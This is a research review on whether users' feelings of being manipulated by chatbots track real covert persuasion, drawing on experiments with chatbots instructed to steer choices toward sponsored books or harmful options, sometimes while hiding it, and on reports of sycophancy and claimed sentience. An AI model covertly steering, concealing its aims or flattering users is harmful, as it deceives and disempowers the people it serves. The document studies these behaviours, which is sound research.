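Users may read a motive into a chatbot's refusal or change of tone because such responses often reveal a motive when they come from a person. Suppose a user asks for help with an angry letter to their sister, and the chatbot declines and suggests that they calm down. If a friend did this, the user could reasonably conclude that the friend disapproved of them or had taken the sister's side. But the chatbot may have learned in safety training to answer most such requests this way, whoever makes them. The user has also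 spent time explaining the quarrel and got nothing for it, which by Campbell's reasoning makes an unfair motive seem more likely.

A chatbot's wording depends partly on chance, so the same message can get a warm answer on Monday and a brisk one on Tuesday. An update or a switch to another model, as in the complaints about ChatGPT's safety router, can change its tone for longer. In that case the user has noticed a real change but mistakes it for an attitude toward them, perhaps because a friend who suddenly becomes curt usually has a reason. This explanation is plausible, but it is based more on how people treat one another than on experiments with refusals.

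Suspicion can then reinforce itself. A user who has decided that the chatbot is trying to control them may take a warm reply as flattery and a cool one as punishment. Neither reply is evidence of manipulation, because the user would have taken either one as confirmation.

### Persecutory beliefs

In rare cases, a belief that a chatbot or its maker is plotting against someone may be part of a delusion. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. A user who wrongly suspected a hidden instruction to retain users, but dropped the idea after reading the system prompt, was mistaken but not deluded. Persecutory delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed.

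The most detailed evidence about chatbots comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), in which Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations. The users, or in some cases their families, had reported psychological harm. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label the logs. The model's labels matched the researchers' moderately well, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

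One user believed that the chatbot was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that someone was watching them. They also declared their love for the chatbot. The user evidently saw the company as an enemy to fear but trusted the chatbot.

The chatbots often gave these users reason to think they were talking to a mind. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. Diagnosing a user as delusional would therefore not establish whether the chatbot had encouraged the delusion.

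Moore and colleagues chose these cases because they involved harm, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore cannot infer from these 19 users how common persecutory beliefs are among people who complain about chatbots, or whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Healthy people also make most of the errors described above, such as overlooking influence they find pleasant and taking a machine's refusal personally.

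## How often the feeling matches a real push

People overlook some pushes and suspect others that never happened. To measure how often each mistake happens, researchers need conversations in which they already know whether the chatbot pushed. The easiest way to get them is to instruct a chatbot to steer some people and not others, then ask everyone what they noticed.

Such an experiment can produce a hit rate, the share of people who report manipulation when a push is present, and a false-alarm rate, the share who report it when none is. The hit rate means little by itself, because someone who suspects every chatbot will never miss a push. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which indicates how strongly a report should shift belief that a push occurred. At a ratio of 1, people report manipulation equally often with or without a push, so a report is no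 evidence of one.

### Two thousand people choose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro came close to measuring both figures in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They had 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States each pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books they saw to be "sponsored", but most readers didn't know this.

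One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. A second group talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to pick a sponsored book. For one of these three, the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing. Another of the three got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels on the books. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

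Afterwards, everyone said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
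| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Among users of the chatbot that simply tried to persuade, 61.2% picked one, but only 22.3% reported bias. Even fewer would probably have reported manipulation, which is a more serious accusation.

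When users of the persuading chatbot complained, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the search group the figure was 24%, barely better than guessing, so most of the people who complained there had probably noticed nothing in particular. Perhaps a tenth of shoppers would call a system biased whatever it does.

How the chatbots persuaded people may help explain why so few noticed. The researchers had language models label which of eleven strategies each book description used. The persuading chatbot used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, but the best predictors of whether someone would choose a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and dull descriptions of them. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Shoppers can see the enthusiasm, but they can't know that the chatbot could have described another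 book more fully and appealingly. The links between strategies and choices are only associations, since the chatbot adapted its strategies to each conversation.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion made the persuasion nearly invisible. Users of the concealing chatbot reported bias at a rate not significantly different from users of the neutral one. But the instructions also made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly persuasive one led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, and about 12 more to report bias. With the concealing chatbot, the increases were 14 and 4. Both chatbots therefore produced roughly one extra report of bias for every three extra sponsored choices, so the concealing chatbot may have escaped notice mostly because it pushed less hard.

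In the group with the warning and labels, 60% of people still reported no bias, even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some of the books. This doesn't show that all of them were fooled. Salvi and his co-authors suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. People may also think that promotion isn't bias if the seller admits to it. In that case, some people in the other groups may also have noticed the push and still reported no bias.

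Few people changed their minds after learning which books were sponsored. Participants could first keep their book or exchange it for one dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group, and by 1.2 points in the search group, though this last drop could have been chance. So some people gave up their book even though the neutral chatbot had hardly pushed them, which suggests that a disclosure can itself create a grievance.

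### What one report is worth

If 100 of 1,000 shoppers talked to the persuading chatbot and the other 900 to the neutral one, then at the rates in the experiment, about 22 of the 100 and 96 of the 900 would report bias. Of those 118 shoppers, 22 would have talked to the persuading chatbot. A report of bias therefore raises the probability that a shopper talked to the persuading chatbot from 10% to about 19%, which is still low.

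The general rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a report = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The prior odds here are 10 to 90, or 0.11. The likelihood ratio is 22.3 ÷ 10.7, or about 2.1, which raises the odds to 0.23, a probability of 19%. For the chatbot that hides its persuasion, the ratio is 14.6 ÷ 10.7, or about 1.4, and the probability rises only to 13%.

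The same calculation works for people who reported no bias. They made up 77.7% of those who used the persuading chatbot and 89.3% of those who used the neutral one, a ratio of 0.87. The table applies these ratios to three starting points.

| Probability of a persuading chatbot beforehand | After a report of bias | After a report, if the chatbot would hide its persuasion | After no report, with open persuasion |
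|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 68% | 58% | 47% |

In every row, the starting probability matters more than whether the user complained. Silence is even weaker evidence than a complaint, since most people say nothing whether or not there was a real push.

The standard errors in the paper leave these ratios uncertain. The ratio is probably between 1.5 and 2.9 for open persuasion and between 0.9 and 2.0 for concealed persuasion. A user's report may therefore be no evidence of persuasion when the chatbot conceals it.

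The 10.7% may also overstate the false-alarm rate, because the neutral chatbot still showed the sponsored books first. That is a mild push, and anyone who complained about it was right. One can roughly correct for this by assuming that everyone who reported bias either knew exactly which books the system favoured or guessed at random. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, and the people who reported bias in this group were right 37.6% of the time, so about 22% of them must have known. Leaving them out lowers the false-alarm rate to about 8.3% and raises the ratio for open persuasion to 2.7. A report of bias would then raise a 10% probability to 23%. The correction is shaky, though, because only 43 people in this group reported bias.

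A larger problem is that this ratio comes from people choosing novels in a single session, and no single likelihood ratio for feeling manipulated applies in every setting. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may be much better at noticing a change in it, or much less willing to notice one.

### Complaints that nobody asked for

Most users who complain about a chatbot do so without a survey question about bias to prompt them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains some evidence about this kind of spontaneous suspicion. The researchers gave 233 people imaginary problems, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about feelings, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. In the money problems, for example, the harmful options were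 a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the user could afford, and one with a hidden subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. A manipulative one had a hidden target among the harmful options. Its scoring scheme gave it 100 points if the user moved to the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A second manipulative chatbot also had a list of tactics from psychology, such as charm and guilt trips.

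People shifted toward a harmful option more often with either manipulative chatbot than with the neutral one. In the money problems, they did so in 61.4% of cases with the first manipulative chatbot and 59.6% with the second. The paper's results section gives 28.3% for the neutral chatbot and its abstract gives 35.8%, but both are far below the rates for the manipulative chatbots. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3% with the first manipulative chatbot, 41.5% with the second and 12.8% with the neutral one.

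At the end, the researchers asked for general impressions without mentioning ulterior motives. Some participants brought them up anyway.

| Chatbot | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, money problems | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Manipulative | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Hardly anyone accused the neutral chatbot of manipulation, so an unprompted complaint might be better evidence than a "yes" to a direct question, perhaps because a person has to be fairly bothered to raise the matter. But the six groups averaged only about 39 people. Even if none of 39 people complains, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%, which would put the ratio for the first manipulative chatbot below 2. For the emotional problems, the ratios are 3.2 and 3.9, but the differences between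 the groups there were not statistically significant.

The chatbot given a list of tactics was no more effective than the one without it, but in the money problems about twice as many people suspected it (roughly 11 against 5). Perhaps the tactics made the chatbot clumsier, and people noticed the clumsiness rather than the influence. With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance.

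Sabour and colleagues take high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. In the money problems, 86.8% of people found the first manipulative chatbot helpful and 78.9% the second, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Their inference is weaker than the figures in the table, because a person can notice a salesman's motive and still find him helpful.

The researchers also conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, even without sophisticated tactics. That slightly overstates the result, because the first manipulative chatbot had each participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The study was also limited in that the choices were imaginary and the researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, who might react differently.

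### Recognisable tactics and changed beliefs

If people notice tactics more than influence, it matters whether the two go together. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related belief on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

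The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. The tactics these methods detected did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

This result comes from automated detectors, so it doesn't show that users' own feelings fail to track influence. But users also rely partly on familiar signs such as unearned praise and commercial language. If those signs have little to do with how much a belief changes, a user could correctly spot a trick that had no effect on them and miss a plain, sensible-sounding sentence that changed their belief.

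Language models did somewhat better when the researchers asked them to predict the change in belief directly. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

Shen and colleagues' experiment included a chatbot with a hidden aim that was good for the user. With a lonely user, for instance, a harmful chatbot might present itself as the only place to turn, while a benevolent one would offer real support and leave the person's independence intact. Both push the user covertly. A participant who felt manipulated by the benevolent chatbot would be right about the push but wrong to think it went against their interests. Most experiments in this field can't separate detecting a push from judging it harmful, because their hidden aims are always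 harmful.

### Warnings during the conversation

Since unaided users miss so much manipulation, one remedy is to tell them about it as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. Every participant talked to a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money into risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and clicking it showed the tactic, the phrase that used it and the aim behind it. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window.

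In an early trial with twelve people, one participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", which shows why help in recognising manipulation might be welcome. Participants often recognised the manipulation without help, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main study. The share of people who notice a push in an experiment therefore depends partly on how obvious the researchers make it.

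In the main study, people without warnings moved an average of 15.30 points out of 100 toward the belief that the chatbot was promoting. Those with warnings moved 3.30 points, 78% less. They also judged the advice more biased, rating it 5.55 on a seven-point scale. The unwarned group rated it 4.30, only just above the middle of the scale, although none of them had received honest advice.

Some of the 15.30 points may not be due to the chatbot. The software offered each person the topics where their belief and confidence were lowest, and very low ratings tend to rise a little when people give them a second time. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so warned participants who argued with it may have faced a weaker push. That would explain part of the difference between the groups.

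Even after a warning, people rarely confronted the chatbot. Only 4.6% of messages in the warned group challenged its motives, while 28.4% argued with the content of the advice and 40.5% showed no resistance. A company that searched its chats for accusations of manipulation would miss most of the users who had reason to make one.

The warnings were unusually accurate because they came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real app could not rely on having. When two of the researchers looked for tactics and hidden aims in 100 replies using only the text, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model given the same task agreed with them hardly better than chance. If people who study manipulation disagree this much about which replies contain it, a user's feeling about a single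 reply is bound to be unreliable too.

The experiment included no honest chatbot, so it could not test whether warnings make people suspicious of honest ones. A warning might help people tell a push from sincere advice, or it might just make them more likely to complain. Suppose a warning raises the hit rate from 22% to 40%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 11%, the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 3.6, and each complaint becomes better evidence of a push. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, the ratio stays at 2, and honest chatbots get almost twice as many complaints.

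Suspicion may spread, though the evidence is slight. After the researchers disclosed the manipulation at the end of the study, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among participants who had received warnings. This loss of trust could lead people to falsely accuse an honest chatbot, though it is not itself a false accusation.

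The book experiment has a similar gap. Reports of bias rose to 39.9% with the warning and labels, but no group saw the labels with a chatbot that described the books neutrally. Labels might have raised the 10.7% figure too, so dividing 39.9 by 10.7 doesn't show that labels make complaints nearly four times as common when the chatbot is biased.

### Approval in everyday use

Experiments usually last a few minutes, and participants know they are in one. The largest body of evidence on ordinary use comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for ones that could "disempower" a user by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgements, or leading them to act against their own values.

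The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate tales of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait, and users seemed to send them as written.

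The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, so a conversation that a user disliked was, if anything, slightly less likely to be risky. Similarly, people in the book experiment rated their experience with the persuading chatbot just as highly as with the neutral one, at about 4.2 out of 5.

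A thumbs-up doesn't mean that the user saw no manipulation. Users may give one to a reply they recognise as flattery, much as some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed preferred replies they had called manipulative. Disempowerment in this sense also covers more than a push from the chatbot. Someone who asks "what should I say" fifty times is handing over their judgement, and the chatbot may only be doing what they ask. Few users rate conversations, so those who do may not be typical.

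Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". An experiment that questions people as soon as the chat ends would record these users as satisfied. Their regret probably depends on how things turned out. That makes it better informed than a first impression in one way, because the user has seen the result, but worse in another, because nobody would feel manipulated if a clumsy message happened to be well received.

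Sharma and colleagues warn that short-term approval may conflict with users' long-term interests. They found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes ranked the more disempowering reply higher. A developer who trained a chatbot on such preferences could make disempowering conversations more common without receiving more complaints.

### Aims that the researchers supplied

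In all four experiments, the chatbot pushed people because the researchers had told it to. Participants who reported bias had noticed the effects of an instruction, much as a subscriber might notice the effects of a company's order to retain customers. The results are useful for judging companies that give such orders, but they don't show whether people can detect an intention of the model's own that nobody wrote into a prompt.

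A chatbot with such instructions arguably does have an intention, whoever supplied it. The version of GPT-4 that tried to make users say "banana" stopped once they had said it, and these chatbots might also have stopped pushing once the choice was certain. But the experiments could not show that people were responding to the intention, because the persuading chatbots also pushed much harder than the neutral ones.

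The ratio of 2.1 therefore compares a strong push with a weak one. A likelihood ratio for intent would compare an intended push with an unintended one of the same strength. These experiments would have produced the same results even if that ratio were 1, which would mean that the feeling carries no information about intent.

The study of warnings suggests that people's beliefs about a chatbot's intent can be only loosely related to the facts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they trusted the chatbot to have had good intentions. The average rating was 5.02 without warnings and 3.51 with them. The chatbot had the same kind of hidden instructions in both groups, so people's views of its intentions differed mainly because of the warnings. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation in real products more often emerges from training than from a deliberate instruction, and they leave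 tests of such chatbots to future work.

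## How to study the feeling and how to judge a single complaint

In the experiments so far, the chatbots that steered people hardest usually sounded pushy too. The persuading bookseller chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives, so a shopper who reported bias may have noticed the steering or only the enthusiasm. Researchers would have to vary the two separately to find out which.

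### Separating the push from the sales talk

Researchers could adapt the book task from Salvi and colleagues. The push could be caveats about the unsponsored books and dull descriptions of them. The suspicious cues could be superlatives and phrases such as "trust me", spread evenly over all the books so they favour none. Each shopper would talk to one of four chatbots. The percentages in the table are invented.

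| Chatbot | What reports of bias would show | Shoppers reporting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes and sounds suspicious | How many people notice a push that sounds like one | 45% |
| Pushes but sounds neutral | How many notice the steering itself | 15% |
| Sounds suspicious but doesn't push | How many accuse a chatbot because of its style | 40% |
| Sounds neutral and doesn't push | How many complain whatever the chatbot does | 10% |

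An experiment that compared only the suspicious-sounding chatbot that pushes with the neutral-sounding honest one would find a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and a complaint would look like good evidence of a push. With the style held fixed, the ratio is only 1.1 for the chatbots that sound suspicious and 1.5 for those that sound neutral, so these shoppers would be reacting mostly to sales talk.

An ordinary question can push someone while sounding neutral. The marketing researchers Fitzsimons and Block ran four studies on the idea that just asking people what they intend to do can change what they do, because they don't see the question as persuasion. A companion chatbot might influence a user this way by asking, "Will we still be talking in the evenings next month?"

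The researcher has to check that the cues alone don't steer shoppers toward sponsored books. If a fifth of the books are sponsored, shoppers who talk to the honest chatbots should choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, however excited the chatbot sounds. People may also misread the cues. Genç and colleagues had 193 people identify the styles of the eight chatbots in their charity experiment. Most recognised optimism or pessimism, but when a chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised the submissiveness. All eight chatbots were also trying to raise money, so the experiment didn't test the cues without an attempt to persuade.

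This design can show whether people notice a push, but not whether they notice an aim behind it. Testing that would require two chatbots that push equally hard. One would have the goal of selling sponsored books and choose its own methods. The other would have no such goal and would add caveats at a fixed rate, set so that both chatbots sold the same share of sponsored books. The counterfactual test could confirm that only the chatbot with the goal stops pushing once a sale is certain.

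If shoppers felt manipulated more often by the chatbot with the goal, their feeling would track an aim in the model. The opposite could also happen, because a chatbot that repeats its caveats after a shopper objects may seem more manipulative than one that adapts.

### The same words with different explanations

A company's purpose may leave no trace in a chatbot's wording, so a second kind of experiment measures how much people's beliefs about the wording matter. Everyone reads the same cancellation message and reply about sleep. One group reads that the company told the chatbot to keep subscribers, a second that training had favoured replies that kept people talking, a third that the model had worked out that guilt would keep this user, and a fourth that it was imitating dialogue from novels. A fifth group gets no explanation. Any systematic difference between the groups' ratings must come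 from the explanations.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to the same chatbot, which was instructed to win them over to a policy without revealing that goal. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and 13.1 with the label alone, but only 6.3 among people who were also shown the aim and instructions.

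People who knew the aim also rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label. The chatbot had the same aim in every group, so this difference came from what participants knew. But the notice disclosed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The conversations were also live, so people who knew the aim could argue back and get different replies, which a fixed transcript would prevent.

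Participants may not absorb an explanation. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) primed 46 people to think of an AI as either having a mind or lacking one. The two groups did not differ in how they described their impressions in their own words, and many people said they were unsure. Their answers to a multiple-choice question at the end differed in the expected direction, but the difference could have been due to chance. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the end what they think caused the reply. They should also ask the group that received no explanation, since 29.5% of the people who saw no notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment falsely remembered an AI label.

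Researchers may be able to avoid deceiving participants with false explanations. They could run one chatbot with an instruction to retain users and another without it, and collect replies until both had produced the same short sentence. They could then tell each group of participants truthfully where its copy came from.

### What to ask, and when

Once a researcher has used the word "manipulate", they can no longer learn whether the participant would have thought of it unprompted. Berthiaume, Rajaobelina and Ricard (2024), in *Multidimensional Perception of Manipulation Scale Validation and Its Impact on Satisfaction*, handled this well in interviews with 20 shoppers by first asking about a recent visit to a shop and only later asking whether the person had felt exploited or controlled.

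For a chatbot, the questions could go in this order, with no chance to go back and change an answer:

1. How did the conversation go?
2. Did anything the chatbot wrote affect what you decided or how you felt? Which sentence?
3. Do you think that sentence was there in order to affect you, or for some other reason?
4. If it was there to affect you, whose purpose was it: the company's, the chatbot's, someone else's, or don't you know?
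5. Did you feel manipulated?

Asking for the sentence lets researchers check the answer against the push they planted, as Salvi and colleagues did by asking which books the system had favoured. The later questions separate whether there was a push, whether it had a purpose and whose purpose it was. Common survey wording combines these. For example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured perceived manipulation with the statement "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me." Someone who felt pushed but thinks a chatbot can't try to do anything might disagree with it.

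Small changes in wording also change the ratings a lot. Every participant in that experiment had talked to a chatbot instructed to hide its goal. On average, they gave 4.87 out of 7 to the statement that the chatbot was trying to influence their opinion, 2.80 to the one about manipulation, and 1.85 to "I feel deceived by my conversation partner." Many apparently noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them but didn't consider it manipulation, which is a defensible view of a chatbot that argues mainly with facts.

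Several published scales cover part of this. Margaret Campbell's six items on manipulative intent, written for advertisements, mostly measure whether people find the persuasion fair. Other researchers adapted them for shops. One adapted item is "The way this atmosphere tries to persuade people seems acceptable to me," and another is that the atmosphere tries to manipulate customers in ways the respondent dislikes. Berthiaume and her colleagues thought these items left out too much, so they developed a 13-item scale covering what shoppers think, what they feel and what they believe the shop got them to do, and tested it on 225 consumers.

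*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) measures beliefs about the chatbot itself with seven items, including "The agent has intentions" and "The agent has a mind of its own." These items concern the chatbot in general, not a particular reply. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present a trust scale for language models in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, but people can distrust a chatbot merely because it makes mistakes.

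Nobody appears to have validated a scale of perceived manipulation for chatbots. Researchers could replace "atmosphere" with "chatbot" in Campbell's items, but they would still need to show that people who had used a chatbot known to push users scored higher than people who had used an honest one with the same style. The crossed experiment could test this.

A study should measure influence as well as feelings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) asked people how objective a flattering chatbot seemed, whether they thought they had behaved rightly in a dispute, and whether they meant to apologise. The warning labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

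Researchers should also repeat the questions after a week or more, because someone who was content at first may feel manipulated after seeing the bill, and someone who was angry may have calmed down. But the first set of questions can make people suspicious, so some participants should answer only the later set.

### How many participants a study needs

Since most people report nothing even when a chatbot pushes them, a small study can easily miss a real difference. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

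n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group expected to report manipulation. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and when there is no real difference the test will still find one about one time in twenty. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which means the study would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. To tell 22% from 10%, roughly the rates for the openly persuasive and the neutral bookseller, each group needs 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0144, or about 143 people.

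| Rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 22% and 10% | 143 |
| 14.6% and 9.6% | 664 |
| 14.6% and 10.7% | 1,137 |
| 22% and 18% | 1,566 |

The number of people needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Salvi and colleagues chose groups of about 400 people to detect a 10-point difference in which books people picked. Groups of that size would give a study only about a 39% chance of detecting a real difference between 14.6% and 10.7%, the rates for the concealing and the neutral bookseller. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that people couldn't notice the concealed persuasion at all.

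Comparing a chatbot that has a goal with an equally pushy one that doesn't might require the largest study, since the rates could easily be as close as 22% and 18%. The crossed experiment needs fewer people for its main questions, because every participant contributes to the estimates for both the push and the cues. But testing whether suspicious cues make a push easier to notice means comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many people as finding an average effect of the same size.

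### Interviews, diaries and logs

Researchers can't learn from numbers alone why someone became suspicious. In an early trial of their warnings, Smith and colleagues reviewed each finished conversation together with the participant. They stopped at the first warning, at the tags the person had opened or ignored, and where the person's replies had changed, and asked what the person had noticed. Rereading the transcript helps people remember, but they may also find suspicious sentences they missed the first time. Interviewers should therefore ask people for their account of the conversation before showing them the transcript.

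Diaries would be better for feelings that build up over weeks with a companion app. Participants could write a few lines after each conversation, saying how it went and whether they had meant to stop earlier. Keeping a diary may make people more watchful than ordinary users, so the entries would be more useful for tracing how a suspicion develops than for estimating how common it is.

Logs show what the chatbot wrote and when the person stopped replying. If they also record the model and system prompt, researchers can rerun the conversation. Comparing the logs with a diary could show whether someone became suspicious after the chatbot changed or without any change. Logs also contain private details like those the subscriber shared about sleep, so participants should be able to remove passages before anyone reads them.

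### Deceiving participants

Researchers can't measure unprompted suspicion if they announce the push in advance. Salvi and colleagues had approval from Princeton's ethics board and recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Afterwards they explained the experiment and let everyone choose again. This is a good model, but people who know that a study may deceive them are probably more suspicious than ordinary customers, which could raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

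After the experiment, researchers should correct any false beliefs the chatbot gave participants. In the study of warning labels, participants were told that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's flattering stance and that it was not a real judgement of their behaviour. This matters when the chatbot has just told someone they were right to quarrel with a friend.

Researchers who plan to question participants again a week later have to wait to explain the push, because knowing about it would influence the answers. That delay is reasonable for a choice between novels, but not for advice about medicine, debts or a relationship, since people might act on it in the meantime. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't plant guilt appeals in a lonely person's companion app. Interviewing such people about pleas they have already received is safer.

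### Repeating the subscriber's conversation

Someone judging a single complaint, perhaps at a consumer organisation or a newspaper, can't assign users to groups, but they can repeat the conversation and change one thing at a time.

The reviewer should start by saving the subscriber's transcript and separating the claims in the complaint. The transcript shows that the chatbot answered a cancellation with a reminder about sleep. The subscriber can describe their hesitation. Whether staying was against their interests depends partly on whether the talks help them sleep. The reply didn't mention the subscription fee, so part of the push may have been hidden. None of this favours any of the four histories. Asking the chatbot for its motive would add only a confession or a denial, and would change the conversation the reviewer wants to repeat.

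Next, the reviewer should send the same messages in several new conversations, because a single reply can be misleading. In trial runs before their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6 Terra refused to argue for one version of a flat tax in 5 of 10 runs with the same instructions. After they changed the wording slightly, it argued for the tax in all 10.

Ten runs can reveal a common behavior but may miss a rarer one. An app that manipulated in 13.5% of replies, as Chai's did in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, would produce no manipulative reply in ten runs almost a quarter of the time. If the subscriber's chatbot makes a guilt appeal in most runs, it has a systematic tendency, which is somewhat more likely to come from a retention instruction or feedback training than from a stray imitation. Identical wording every time suggests that someone at the company wrote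 the message. But a model can also imitate the same familiar scene repeatedly, and frequency alone can't show whether it reasons about guilt.

### Changing one fact

The reviewer can then add a sentence to the cancellation message: "It has just renewed for a year, so I'm paying until next October anyway." The user is still cancelling, but persuading them to stay would no longer affect this year's payment. Other runs need an irrelevant sentence in its place as a control.

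If the appeals become much rarer only when the subscription has already renewed, they probably depend on whether a payment is at stake, which favours a retention instruction or reasoning about guilt as the explanation. If they continue after renewal, a habit learned from feedback training or imitation becomes more likely, although the chatbot might instead be trying to prolong the conversation or secure next year's renewal.

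The reviewer needs more than a handful of runs here too. Suppose the chatbot makes a guilt appeal in 6 of 10 runs with the irrelevant sentence and 2 of 10 with the renewal. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. By the formula for sample size, distinguishing a 60% rate from a 20% rate takes about 20 runs of each version.

This is a rough version of the formal test of intent, and an outside reviewer can't do it properly. The chatbot may not believe the user, or the app may give it account details that contradict the message. The reviewer can't correct those details or check how the model understood them. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model wants to keep subscribers or has learned to plead whenever a payment is at risk.

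### Other models and other accounts

An investigator can test whether the plea is peculiar to the app by giving the same conversation to several unrelated models without a system prompt. If most of them write something similar, imitation becomes more likely, since nobody told them to retain a subscriber. If none do, the app's own instructions or training become more likely causes. But models from different companies may share habits from similar feedback training, so agreement between them doesn't prove imitation.

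Differences between models are also hard to interpret. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios with a simulated user, and another model rated each conversation from 0 to 10 for each of 15 kinds of manipulation. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, had average total scores above 30, clearly higher than the other nine. But DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed considerably when the researchers changed its system prompt. If the subscriber's app pleads and another app doesn't, the reviewer can't tell whether the model or the prompt is responsible. Because a model rated conversations with a simulated user, the scores are also poor evidence of how often real customers meet such tactics.

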